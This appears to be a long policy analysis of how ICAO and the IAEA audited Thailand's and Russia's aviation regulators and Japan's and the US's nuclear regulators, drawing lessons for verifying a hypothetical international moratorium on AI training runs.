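The Asian restrictions hurt Thai airlines immediately. By 30 March 2015 the airlines had cancelled about 100 charter flights to Japan and refunded or changed some 30,000 tickets, Malay Mail (2015) reported. Budget carriers suffered most. Thai Airways expected to cancel at least five charters the following month, according to Coconuts' *Thai airlines face bans after safety review*, while the new low-cost airline NokScoot had to delay much of its planned network.

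These figures cover only the first weeks and leave out routes that airlines would have opened if they could. The Philippines offers a rough guide to the longer-term cost. Philippine Airlines' revenue grew by only 0.3% a year between 2008 and 2013, according to Jaengprajak, and its share of the country's international passengers fell from 33% in 2005 to 24% in 2013. But Philippine carriers also faced a European ban, and low-cost rivals were taking passengers from Philippine Airlines, so Thailand's losses were probably smaller.

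Tourism does not seem to have suffered lasting harm. Jaengprajak predicted in 2015 that foreign airlines would carry the visitors that Thai airlines could not. In 2024, while Thailand was still in Category 2, it received more than 35 million foreign tourists.

Thailand cleared ICAO's flag in a little over two years but took more than nine to regain the American rating. The difference is consistent with what Thai airlines stood to lose, since they had urgent business in Asia and almost none in the United States. The pandemic also delayed the process, so this may not be the whole explanation.

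### Why Thailand complied

Thailand had good reason to worry about its reputation for safety. Air transport and spending by tourists who arrived by air made up about 15.5% of its economy in 2019 and supported more than four million jobs, according to Farice and Tayyab. But Thailand depended on tourism before 2015 too, and had neglected earlier warnings. eTurboNews traces ICAO's warnings to 2009. The head of the old department said that ICAO had raised the same issues in 2011 and that bureaucracy had prevented a quick solution, according to Thai PBS's *Civil aviation chief assures high safety standard*.

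By March 2015, foreign governments had started turning Thai flights away. The effect of these restrictions is hard to separate from that of the army taking power in 2014, because a military government could reorganise a department in months. But that government had been in office for most of a year before the restrictions began, and most of the reforms came afterwards.

It helped that Thailand could fix the problem with money, new staff and foreign experts. Some airlines may have profited from easy certificates, but weak inspections gave the Thai state no advantage over its neighbours, and the government lost nothing of strategic value by strengthening them.

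State A would be in Thailand's position if its AI regulator had approved the training run through incompetence. It could hire examiners, accept foreign help and review the permit. If its government had ordered the approval to get a stronger model, correcting the fault would mean giving up the model. Other states could impose trade restrictions, as under one proposal for AI, but these would work only if A expected to lose more from them than it would gain from the model.

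## Russia's registration of leased aircraft since 2022

Russia's regulator broke a basic rule of aviation in 2022 because the government ordered it to, whereas Thailand's regulator had certified airlines badly because it had too few staff. In its last full audit of Russia, in 2014–2015, ICAO had given the country a score of 80.69%, well above the world average. ICAO nevertheless learned of the breach within weeks and warned all its members within about three months, but more than four years later Russia is still flying the leased aircraft.

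### Why an aircraft has only one register

Every aircraft that flies abroad has the nationality of the state that registers it. Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two states at once. An owner can move an aircraft to another state's register, but Article 19 requires the transfer to follow national law. In practice, the first state takes the aircraft off its register before the second adds it.

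The state of registry also issues or validates the certificate of airworthiness, which confirms that the aircraft is fit to fly, and licenses the radio. The crew must carry both documents on international flights. A state takes on further safety duties when it registers an aircraft, according to Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council reviews dual registration of commercial aircraft by Russian Federation*. If two states register the same aircraft, each may leave the maintenance checks to the other. They may also disagree about whether it is fit to fly, and an inspector at a foreign airport then has to decide which certificate to accept.

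Irish leasing companies owned a large part of the Russian fleet and kept the aircraft on the registers of Ireland and Bermuda. Nineteen members of ICAO's governing Council counted 515 of these aircraft, worth about $10 billion, in evidence attached to ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022).

### Decree 411

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union ordered its companies to end their leases with Russian airlines. The airlines essentially stopped paying rent, according to AIN's *ICAO Calls on Russia to Cease Dual Aircraft Registration* (2022). In early March, Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of aircraft that Russian airlines were flying, so the airlines could not lawfully fly them abroad.

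The Russian government adopted Decree 411 on 19 March, and it took effect four days later. It let airlines put aircraft leased from companies in countries that Russia considered "unfriendly" on the Russian register without proving that the aircraft had left a foreign register, and most had not. Ireland and Bermuda remove an aircraft only when its owner asks, and the owners wanted their aircraft back.

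The decree worked much like an exemption, since it let a particular group of airlines skip a step that the general rule requires. Vitaly Savelyev, the transport minister, openly gave the reason when he told the upper house of parliament on 22 March that Russia would not return the aircraft: "If we did, Russia would remain without aviation." He also said that Western companies could no longer maintain them, because Russia had "appropriated foreign property".

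Savelyev also said that Russia had already transferred almost 800 aircraft. Niles's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners* reports that ICAO found only about 450 aircraft on two registers, so Savelyev's figure was probably too high or included aircraft that were on only one.

### ICAO's response

ICAO started work before the decree existed, because Russia had already asked its airlines to re-register their leased aircraft.

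| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 March | The Council discusses the re-registrations and asks ICAO's staff to clarify the situation with Russia |
| 18 March | ICAO shares other states' information about suspended certificates with its members |
| 28 March | ICAO sends Russia a mandatory information request |
| 26 May | A validation committee decides to confirm a significant safety concern if Russia has not resolved the problem by 15 June |
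| 15 June | ICAO confirms the concern and notifies Russia and all other members |
| 22 June | The Council finds that Russia has breached the Convention |
| 3 August | ICAO informs all 193 members of the breaches |
| Mid-September | ICAO shows a red flag beside Russia's name on its public website |
| 27 September to 7 October | The Assembly meets and adopts a resolution condemning Russia |

ICAO issued the warning twelve weeks after the decree took effect, and it never sent anyone to Russia. Several states had told it that Russian airlines might be flying abroad with certificates those states had suspended. ICAO posted this information on a secure website and reminded all members of their duty to check foreign airlines.

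In its information request, ICAO asked Russia how it made sure that aircraft had left other registers before adding them to its own. Russia sent no evidence that they had. ICAO treated the missing evidence, together with the continued flights, as an immediate risk, and did not have to prove that any particular aircraft was unsafe.

ICAO gave Russia 90 days to fix the problem before publishing the warning, so the public learned of it later than governments did. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes international condemnation of Russia for violation of aviation rules* (2022) describes the separate notice of 3 August, which followed the Council's decision.

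ICAO could work this quickly because Ireland and Bermuda had registers to compare with Russia's, and both published lists of the aircraft concerned. Anyone could also follow many of the flights on tracking websites. State B would rarely have a second set of records for a training run in state A. It might get one if chip sellers had to record where the chips went, but those records would not show what A's laboratory had trained on them.

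### Russia's objections

Russia's paper for the 2025 Assembly, *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), argued that ICAO had issued the warning for political reasons and without an on-site audit. It said that the 2014–2015 audit had raised no significant safety concern, that Russia's score of 80.69% was still valid, and that ICAO had not asked to carry out another audit before the dispute began.

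Russia's score was still valid only in the sense that ICAO had not changed it. The committee that discussed Russia's paper noted in ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee* (2025) that ICAO changes its answer to an audit question only after an audit or another formal check. ICAO had not re-examined the answers behind Russia's score, which were more than six years old by the time of the decree.

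A new audit might not have lowered the score by much. Because each question carries little weight, Russia could have failed several questions on aircraft registration and still scored about 80%.

A visit also would not have settled the main question of whether the aircraft had left their foreign registers. The authorities in Ireland and Bermuda knew, and Russia's decree allowed the aircraft to be registered without asking them. Auditors in Moscow could have learned more about how well Russian airlines were maintaining the aircraft, but the warning was not based on maintenance.

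Russia also cited its safety record, an average of 1.6 accidents per million departures in 2020–2024, against 2.0 for ICAO members overall. But more than two of those five years came before the decree, so the average is weak evidence of the decree's effect on safety. A low accident rate also would not make a second registration valid.

Russia had a better argument about the public warning. The red flag covers the airworthiness of Russian aircraft as a whole, although thousands of them have never been on two registers. According to Russia, ICAO's secretary general, Juan Carlos Salazar, acknowledged this in September 2022. A traveller who looks up Russia on the website can't tell which aircraft are affected. ICAO could fix this by publishing a sentence or two on the cause of each warning.

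### Whether the warning was political

The charge of political bias has some basis. The nineteen Council members that brought the evidence were asking the Council to condemn Russia, so Russia could not regard any of them as neutral, and the leasing companies had billions of dollars at stake. The Council decided by majority rather than by consensus. The Assembly's resolution, reproduced in ICAO's *Condemnation of Russian Federation* (2023), also covered Russia's violation of Ukrainian airspace, so governments could not vote on the aircraft alone.

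The order of events counts against the charge. The audit programme's validation committee reached its conclusion on 26 May, almost four weeks before the Council voted, and its reasons concerned registrations and certificates, not the invasion. Other states' reports about Russia were accurate, though their motives may explain why they made them so promptly. Russia's paper refers to "so-called" dual registration and blames it on foreign sanctions, but offers no evidence that the aircraft had left the other registers.

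Russia says it told ICAO in August 2022, within the deadline, what it had done about the warning. The Council reported in ICAO's *Infractions à la Convention relative à l'aviation civile internationale* (2025) that it had received nothing from Russia about remedies since the Assembly's resolution. Both statements can be true, because the Assembly adopted the resolution after August. Neither suggests that Russia stopped using the aircraft.

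It is hard to know whether ICAO would have treated a less isolated country the same way. The best comparison would be a state that had seized leased aircraft on a similar scale while staying on good terms with most of ICAO's Council, but there may be none, since Russia itself calls its situation unprecedented. Auditors of AI regulators would also face accusations of political bias, because the states most eager to report a suspicious exemption would usually be rivals of the country that granted it. Their best response would be evidence that a third country could check for itself.

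### A capable regulator that followed orders

Russia scored 77.4% for airworthiness in 2022, above the 75% that ICAO wanted states to reach by 2024. That score may have been accurate. It measured whether Russia had the laws, staff and procedures to oversee aviation, and a regulator that has these can also carry out an improper order efficiently.

Thailand had also scored about 80% before its collapse, but its problems built up over ten years as traffic outgrew the regulator. More frequent audits would probably have caught them, but would not have helped much with Russia. Even after a flawless ICAO audit in January 2022, the government could still have changed the rules in March.

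An auditor who checked only whether the regulator followed Russian law would have found no breach, because the decree had changed the law. The breach was apparent only by comparison with the Convention. If A's government could rewrite the conditions for exemptions by decree, B would need to hear about each change when it happened, and a favorable report on the regulator from the year before would be of little use.

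Russia also made detection easy by publishing the order. A government that wanted a stronger AI model could instead instruct its regulator by telephone to grant an exemption, and leave the regulator to write a plausible justification for it.

### Who refused the aircraft and who accepted them

China banned double-registered aircraft from its airspace, and Niles thinks this is probably why Russia pressed Bermuda to remove them from its register. Bermuda refused. China did not accept Russian registration alone, even though its relations with Russia were much better than those of Western governments.

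Other countries let the aircraft in after their certificates had been suspended. The evidence before the Council lists flights of such aircraft by Russian airlines to or from Egypt, Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Sri Lanka. The Egyptian flights took place between 3 and 6 March, within days of the suspensions, so Egypt may not have known about them. The flights to Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan and the one from Sri Lanka came after ICAO had written to all its members on 18 March. All the flights preceded the formal warning in June, so they do not show how many countries ignored the warning.

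In September 2026 Dmitry Yadrov, the head of Russia's aviation regulator, was asked whether ICAO could close Russian airspace. He replied that it "can only recommend" and said that Russia still had air links with 37 countries (Шафирко, 2026, *В Росавиации заявили об отсутствии у ИКАО права закрывать небо России*). Airlines may serve some of these routes with aircraft that have only one registration.

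ICAO's warning put less pressure on Russia than on Thailand, partly because Western governments had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines over the war and by then had little access left to withdraw. Returning the aircraft, however, would have deprived Russia of much of its fleet.

Sanctions on spare parts have hurt Russian airlines more than the ICAO warning has. The airlines rely on indirect imports to keep more than 700 jets flying, ch-aviation reported in October 2025. A year later, nearly a fifth of the largest airlines' aircraft were on the ground, about twice the normal share, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). Russia had asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance included. But governments imposed the sanctions because of the invasion and would have done so without any ICAO warning.

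### The Council elections and the 2025 Assembly

Russia lost its seat on the ICAO Council in October 2022, although it was the only candidate for the one remaining seat. FlightGlobal reported that it received 80 votes and needed 86, while the ten countries elected in the same round each received between 147 and 152. No country had ever lost a Council seat this way before, according to ch-aviation's *Russia loses ICAO governing council re-election bid*. Russia called the result "a purely political step" and unsuccessfully asked for another vote.

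Russia tried again in 2025 to win a seat on ICAO's Council and got 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*. It fell six votes short both times. The results don't show how many governments cared about the leased aircraft, because they were also voting on a country that had invaded Ukraine. Unlike the FATF, which suspended Russia in 2023, ICAO let it remain a member in good standing, so Russia could still bring proposals to the Assembly.

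In its 2025 paper, Russia asked the Assembly to rescind the 2022 resolution and to change how ICAO assigns and publishes warnings. The Executive Committee, in which all members can take part, instead recommended that the Assembly confirm the resolution and urge Russia to comply. Most delegations that spoke supported this, and many called the process technical and not political. A few objected that the matter was outside ICAO's technical mandate.

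One delegation disputed the chair's summary and requested a secret ballot. The chair put the challenge to a show of hands, and a large majority upheld the summary. The committee voted secretly on another resolution, about interference from Russian territory with satellite navigation, with 89 in favour, 19 against and 42 abstentions. A secret vote on the aircraft might therefore have revealed more reluctance than the show of hands did.

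### The position in late 2026

ICAO's warning was still in place when Russia complained about it in September 2025, and it probably remains because Russian airlines are still flying the aircraft. Russia has made some progress with individual aircraft. Aeroflot, the largest Russian airline, hoped to complete insurance settlements for four more by the end of 2026, according to AEX.RU's *"Аэрофлот" планирует завершить страховое урегулирование по четырем самолетам* (2026). Once a settlement transfers ownership, the new owner can ask Ireland or Bermuda to remove the aircraft from its register.

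The government does not seem to expect the dispute to end soon. In November 2026 the transport ministry drafted a decree to extend the special rules for leased foreign aircraft until 2028, according to AEX.RU's *Режим эксплуатации иностранных самолетов хотят продлить до 2028 года* (2026).

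## Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

In June 2007 a team of foreign regulators reviewed Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) through the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant, and the following year Japan replaced NISA. The 2007 reviewers had noticed some of the weaknesses that investigators criticised after the accident, but had described them mildly, and the IRRS did not oblige Japan to act on their advice.

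### How an IRRS mission works

The IAEA launched the IRRS in 2006 by combining several older review services. A mission begins when a government asks for one. Outside the European Union, which requires such reviews, a government can wait as long as it likes to ask.

The government also chooses the scope. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the service as a set of separate modules, so a state can leave out whole subjects, such as radioactive waste or emergency planning. In 2007 Japan asked the IAEA to review only the safety of nuclear power plants, not radiation protection.

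The regulator then assesses itself by answering a questionnaire based on the IAEA's safety standards. It sends its answers to the reviewers, along with its laws and internal documents.

Next, a few reviewers make a preparatory visit. In February 2007 five of them spent four days in Tokyo, where they reviewed NISA's self-assessment and chose subjects for discussion. They also asked for more evidence, including the full set of licensing documents for a recent reactor. They proposed meetings with local inspectors, plant operators, local governments and non-governmental organisations to give the main team "sufficient contact with reality". The reviewers and NISA then agreed on a list, and the final programme included two industry bodies but no local government or citizens' group.

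The main team consists mostly of senior regulators from other countries. They interview officials, read documents and watch national inspectors at work. They write recommendations, suggestions and notes of good practice, and tie each to a passage in the IAEA's standards. Broadly, a recommendation means the country falls short of a requirement, while a suggestion proposes a better way of meeting one.

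The regulator can comment on a draft before the team leaves. The IAEA sends the final report to the government some months later, and Japan's reports are public. The government can then invite a smaller team back to check its progress.

The 2007 report describes the IRRS as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another. It also warns against comparing countries by their numbers of recommendations, which do not measure the quality of a regulator. This is sensible because a team that examines waste sites and research reactors will probably make more recommendations than one that looks only at power plants. But it means that a rival state has no equivalent of ICAO's score and has to read each finding and decide how serious it is.

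### Six days in June 2007

Ten experts from nine countries carried out the main mission from 25 to 30 June, led by André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French nuclear regulator. For the first three days they split into two groups and discussed subjects such as staffing, inspection and ageing reactors, usually spending half a day on each subject. Japanese officials opened each session with a presentation, and the experts then commented and asked questions.

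On the Thursday, four of the ten went to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the only power plant on the programme. It belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owned Fukushima Daiichi. The other six stayed in Tokyo to interview other government bodies and the industry.

The team gave NISA a draft at lunchtime on Friday. NISA had the afternoon to consider it, and the team went through NISA's comments the next morning before presenting its conclusions. The IAEA issued the final report almost six months later, on 20 December.

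With so little time, the reviewers depended heavily on what NISA told them. They could check its account against the documents and the interviews with other organisations, but they watched its inspectors work at only one plant.

### A regulator inside the industry ministry

NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. Within the ministry, it came under the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which helped set energy policy. The IAEA's standards required a regulator to be effectively independent of any organisation that promoted nuclear technology.

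The reviewers concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. They noted that the law required the minister to put safety before promotion if the two conflicted. But the same minister signed the reactor licences, and the reviewers did not say whether NISA was independent of METI as a whole.

The reviewers' chapter on staffing gives a reason for doubt. Some of NISA's staff were mid-career experts it had hired, mostly from the private sector. Others had joined METI from university and moved between its departments, usually every two or three years. An official could therefore go from regulating reactors to working for a department that promoted nuclear power. The reviewers worried that NISA would lose expertise through this rotation and suggested different patterns, but they did not raise the conflict of interest.

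The reviewers made a firmer recommendation about the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body in the Cabinet Office that checked NISA's licensing work. The two bodies' responsibilities seemed "intertwined", and the reviewers wanted Japan to clarify them. They also recorded that NISA had always reached a consensus with the bodies that gave a second opinion on its licensing reviews. This may have meant that NISA did its work well or that the second check was weak, but the reviewers did not pursue the question in their report.

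### Inspections at set times

The reviewers were more direct about inspections. Japanese law fixed the types and frequency of inspections and limited them to certain periods. Inspectors could enter a plant at other times, but they had no general right to inspect it, interview staff or demand documents. In some cases they relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator.

The team recommended that inspectors have the authority to do all of this at any time. It also recommended that NISA clarify when it could shut down a plant for poor performance, since its power to do so was clear only when equipment was faulty.

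These criticisms were serious because an operator that knows when inspectors may ask questions can prepare for them. Yet the same chapter concludes that Japan's approach to inspection was "systematic and robust" and generally consistent with the IAEA's requirements. The executive summary lists five high-priority matters, including staffing, management and relations with industry. The list omits both recommendations on inspectors' access and shutdown powers, so a minister who read only the summary would not have learned of them.

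The team also addressed the recommendation on access to NISA, although NISA could not change the law itself.

### Preparing for severe accidents

Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a defined set of accidents, called its design basis. An earthquake or tsunami larger than they planned for can cause a worse accident. In 2007 Japanese regulations did not require operators to prepare for such accidents, because the authorities believed preventive measures made the plants safe enough. But NISA had strongly urged operators to prepare voluntarily.

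The reviewers described this arrangement accurately. They responded with a suggestion, not a recommendation, that NISA continue developing a systematic approach to accidents beyond the design basis. They did not propose making the operators' measures compulsory, and the five priorities in the summary do not include this subject.

The team was more direct about Japan's failure to learn from accidents abroad. Events at foreign plants had usually led to no countermeasures in Japan. After several pipe breaks abroad, for example, the industry acted only once Japanese plants had shown the same risk. The team recommended that NISA use inspection and enforcement to make operators learn from foreign plants.

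The mission covered eight areas, which did not include emergency preparedness, and it did not visit Fukushima Daiichi. The report refers briefly to new guides on designing plants for earthquakes but never mentions tsunamis.

### The inquiries after the accident

The inquiries that followed the Fukushima accident, including one by the Japanese parliament, blamed complacency, safety practices that had fallen behind international standards, and regulators' collusion with the companies they supervised (Yamaguchi, 2016, *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*, Associated Press).

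The parliamentary inquiry found in its July 2012 report that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006, a year before the reviewers arrived, that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity at Fukushima Daiichi. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but did not order it to act.

The IRRS team could hardly have discovered this, because it was reviewing how NISA worked in general, not whether a particular plant could survive a flood. It would have needed the files on Fukushima Daiichi or an official willing to raise the matter. The parliamentary inquiry had legal powers to obtain documents, and after the accident it knew which ones to ask for.

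Collusion would also have been hard to detect in formal meetings. The reviewers had almost the opposite impression, that NISA tended to direct and overrule the operators instead of listening to them. They encouraged more trust between the two sides and praised NISA's programme for managing its relations with industry and the public as best practice. Both accounts could be right, since a regulator may be overbearing about routine paperwork and still avoid a dispute over an expensive sea wall.

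The reviewers knew that operators had hidden safety problems. They described planned cover-ups and data falsification by TEPCO that came to light after a tip-off from industry staff. But they treated these mainly as misconduct by operators that the authorities had handled well, and called METI's investigation of the cover-ups a "most positive example" of fact-finding.

The team knew about other weaknesses but understated them. NISA belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, inspectors could use their full powers only at set times, and operators' preparations for severe accidents were voluntary. The team could have put all three at the front of its report with the evidence it already had.

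A harsher report might not have changed what happened in 2011. The reviewers could not make Japan rewrite its laws, and the tsunami struck little more than three years after the IAEA issued their report. Japan later reformed its inspections, but even with the accident as motivation, it took more than four years from the recommendation to fully introduce the new system.

### The same advice nine years later

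Japan had not requested a follow-up mission by the time of the accident. In 2012 it created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is attached to the Ministry of the Environment instead of METI. The prime minister appoints its commissioners with parliament's consent. After a five-year transition, NRA staff may no longer transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear power. Japan also made severe-accident preparations compulsory and required old plants to meet new standards.

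The government requested another IRRS mission in December 2013, and the team arrived in January 2016. According to IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016), the team had 19 experts from 17 countries and stayed for almost two weeks. The mission covered reactors, fuel plants, waste and radiation sources. Japan again excluded some areas, including emergency preparedness outside nuclear sites and the work then under way at Fukushima Daiichi, although the team observed the NRA's inspectors there.

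The reviewers praised the NRA's independence and how quickly Japan had applied the lessons of the accident. But they found that the inspection system was essentially unchanged since their predecessors had criticised it. Inspectors still depended on agreements with operators for access outside the periods set by law. If they noticed a problem on an ordinary visit, they needed approval from the commission or a senior official before carrying out an inspection in response. The NRA could not begin some inspections during shutdowns until the operator had applied for them.

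In one control room, the team also saw inspectors check the instruments on their list but ignore numerous alarms and the operators' response to them. An auditor who read only the completed checklist would have found nothing wrong with the inspection.

Yamaguchi reported that Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who helped the team, told reporters the 2007 mission had raised the same problem with inspections but Japan had never acted on it. The NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, accepted that the inspection system needed improvement.

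This time the reviewers addressed their recommendation to the government, which could propose a new law. They asked it to simplify the inspection rules, give inspectors a formal right of access at any time and let lower-ranking officials decide when to respond to a problem. Their summary also listed a change in the law among its main points. Japan received the final report on 23 April 2016 (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *The final report for Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission*, 2016).

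### The new law and the missions of 2020 and 2026

The NRA set up a group to study inspection reform soon after the team left. It adapted the American system, in which regulators use performance data and inspection results to decide where to look more closely, and sent staff to the United States for training. Parliament passed the necessary law on 7 April 2017, about fifteen months after the mission and almost ten years after the original advice.

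In January 2020, twelve experts from eleven countries returned for a follow-up. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020) records that they closed ten of the thirteen recommendations and twelve of the thirteen suggestions from 2016. They also made one new recommendation on protecting workers from radiation and four more on transport, which Japan had added to the review's scope.

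Inspectors now had the right to enter facilities at any time, and The Japan Times (2020) reported that the team counted this right among the NRA's achievements. Inspectors had practised unannounced inspections during the trial of the new system. IAEA (2020) announced that Japan had strengthened its inspections.

The reform was still incomplete, as the NRA was testing the new system alongside the old one, planned to introduce it fully in April and had not yet written its detailed annual plans. The reviewers nonetheless closed the recommendation on inspections because of the progress so far and their "confidence in effective completion". They had good reason, since Japan had changed the law and trained its inspectors. But a rival state that saw only the word "closed" could easily assume that the reviewers had checked the finished system. ICAO is stricter, because it waits until a state has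 finished its corrections.

The team leader, Ramzi Jammal, also urged the NRA to have more contact with the nuclear industry to get safety information early. The mission's report adds that regulators can benefit from training courses run by the companies they oversee. This may be good technical advice, and reviewers had given similar advice in 2007. But the report does not discuss how the NRA could follow it without becoming too close to the industry, even though the inquiries had blamed collusion for the accident.

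Another mission took place from 26 January to 6 February 2026. Japan received the mission's report on 6 May, and the NRA had put it online by 13 May (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026). Two months earlier, on 2 March, Japan's ambassador had told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the mission had confirmed further improvements in the country's regulatory framework (Kaifu, *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2026). A government can therefore publicise a review's favourable findings before the full report is public.

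### Whether regulators speak openly only without penalties

People who defend voluntary reviews argue that a regulator will discuss its weaknesses openly only if nobody will punish it for them. Its officials know better than any visitor where it is failing, but if their country could lose access to foreign markets over an honest answer, they have a reason to say as little as possible and to rehearse their answers. The mock audits that American aviation officials held before ICAO's visit fit this argument fairly well. A voluntary review may also attract governments that would refuse a compulsory one.

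Japan's experience gives the argument some support. In 2007 NISA described the limits on its inspectors and the government's plan to cut administrative staff by 5%. Before the 2016 mission, the NRA noted in its self-assessment that the inspection law was complex. Shima's admission that Japan had ignored the earlier advice was unusually frank for an official whose agency was under review.

Much of what NISA disclosed in 2007 was not secret, though. The limits on inspections were written into Japanese law, so foreign experts could have found them without help. The reviewers most needed officials to be candid about the tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi, but nothing in their report suggests that anyone mentioned it, even though Japan faced no penalty for doing so. NISA's officials may have kept quiet to protect their careers or their relations with TEPCO, or because the review did not cover individual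 plants. A promise of no international penalty would not have removed any of these reasons.

Openness did not lead to action either. Japan knew about the problem with inspections in 2007 but did not act on it until after the 2016 mission. The IAEA imposed no penalty after either mission, so the absence of penalties cannot explain why reform followed only the second. The accident is probably a better explanation. It discredited the old system and led to a new regulator that wanted greater powers, and the 2016 report helped that regulator make its case to the government. In 2007 NISA either did not press for a new law or could not persuade METI to propose one.

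The aviation cases also suggest that the threat of penalties does not stop auditors from finding problems. Thailand had strong reason to hide its failings in 2015, but ICAO's auditors still found them by checking laws, staff and records, which are hard to fake in a few months. Penalties would be more likely to silence an official who knew that a minister had ordered an improper decision.

This problem would be worse in a review of A's AI regulator. The IAEA can promise not to punish a country for what its officials tell reviewers, but B could not, because it would use the report to decide whether to keep obeying the moratorium. An examiner in A who admitted that the government had forced through an exemption would give B a reason to leave. If the reviewers kept the admission confidential, the examiner might speak more freely, but B would not learn that the exemption had been forced through.

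Country A would also control the timing and scope of a voluntary review. It could exclude the office that grants exemptions, or delay the review. Japan's 2016 review mission took place 25 months after the government requested it, and Country A's exempted training project would have ended after 18 months.

States could hold two reviews. The first would be confidential, on the IAEA's model, and would help an honest regulator find and correct its weaknesses. The second would be compulsory and would serve rival states, since other governments could read its findings. The two would need different staff, because officials would soon stop confiding in reviewers who might return the next year as auditors.

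## The United States nuclear regulator between international reviews

Foreign regulators reviewed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) through the IAEA's IRRS in 2010 and followed up in 2014, and both reports were favourable. Since February 2025 President Trump has put the NRC's rules under White House review and dismissed one of its commissioners. The Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, has also gained influence over the NRC's work. A foreign government looking for the IAEA's opinion of the NRC will find only the favourable reports from before these changes.

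### The missions of 2010 and 2014

An IRRS team of twenty, led by Jukka Laaksonen of Finland, spent almost two weeks with the NRC in October 2010. They visited two power plants and watched NRC staff conduct inspections and an emergency exercise. The NRC had limited the mission to operating power reactors because it thought a full review would be too burdensome. One reviewer, Liu Hua, came from China, so an IRRS mission can let an official from a rival state observe a regulator from the inside.

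The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the United States of America* (2011) concluded that the American system was comprehensive, consistent and mature. It made only two recommendations, both about how the NRC documented and reviewed its own management (Gavrilas, 2024, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation*). The report dealt with independence in two short sections, neither of which led to a recommendation.

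American law gave the NRC much more protection than Japan's regulator had at the time. Congress created the NRC in 1975 because the previous agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Five commissioners serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law lets a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", as quoted in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

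Five experts returned in 2014. They closed one of the recommendations and 19 of the 20 suggestions, and added a suggestion about reactors about to be dismantled. The United States ended the process in April 2016 with a final letter to the IAEA on the remaining items.

### Plans for another mission

In 2022 the commissioners told their staff to consider inviting a new mission. At a 2023 review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, other governments noted that the last full mission was in 2010 and told the United States to decide on the scope and timing of the next one.

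Gavrilas, then the NRC's most senior official below the commissioners, gave them the options in September 2024. She recommended a mission on radioactive materials, such as medical sources, fuel and waste, rather than reactors. All the options left out small modular and advanced reactors, the designs the government is now most eager to see approved, partly because the NRC needed to concentrate on licensing them.

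A materials mission might still have examined the NRC's independence, since every host has to assess its basic legal framework and regulatory processes, whatever else the mission covers. But it would also have taken a lot of work. Nearly all the foreign regulators Gavrilas's staff consulted said a repeat mission took at least as much as the first. The board representing the American states that regulate radioactive materials advised against taking part.

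The NRC was still "evaluating" a mission when it completed its national report in August 2025. Even if the commissioners had accepted the recommendation at once, the reviewers might have arrived too late. They would have come around October 2026 if the mission had taken as long to arrange as Japan's did.

### What changed from February 2025

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews agencies' significant rules, but the NRC used to be exempt. On 18 February 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which ended that exemption for all independent agencies and required their chairs to consult the White House regularly about policies and priorities.

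Camacho (2026) reported in *How the NRC lost its independence* that, in practice, the NRC can now publish a draft rule only after OIRA agrees to it. If the two agencies cannot agree, the president decides. OIRA has reviewed even routine measures, such as the annual rule that sets licence fees.

Executive Order 14300 followed on 23 May. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), the order told the NRC to set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, reorganise, and cut staff, although the teams that license new reactors could grow. The NRC also had to revise its regulations with the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. It had nine months to propose the new rules and eighteen to finish them.

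The NRC has missed those deadlines for some of the rules. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC plans webinars on reactor licensing rulemaking* (2026) reports that the agency published a proposal for extensive changes to reactor licensing on 16 July 2026, which was almost five months late. A September timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that wants faster licensing, gives dates between January and March 2027 for several others.

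On 13 June 2025, the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, to say that his position was terminated. Hanson, who had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce, called the dismissal illegal. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, announced her resignation on 29 July, citing family reasons. Two people told Camacho anonymously that Caputo felt passed over for the chair and was leaving in protest or to avoid being fired.

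The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lost more than 10% of its staff in the year after Trump took office. About a third of those who left had accepted buyouts offered across the government. The NRC also fired its executive director for operations, and its general counsel resigned. The new general counsel had just held the same job at the Energy Department in an acting capacity.

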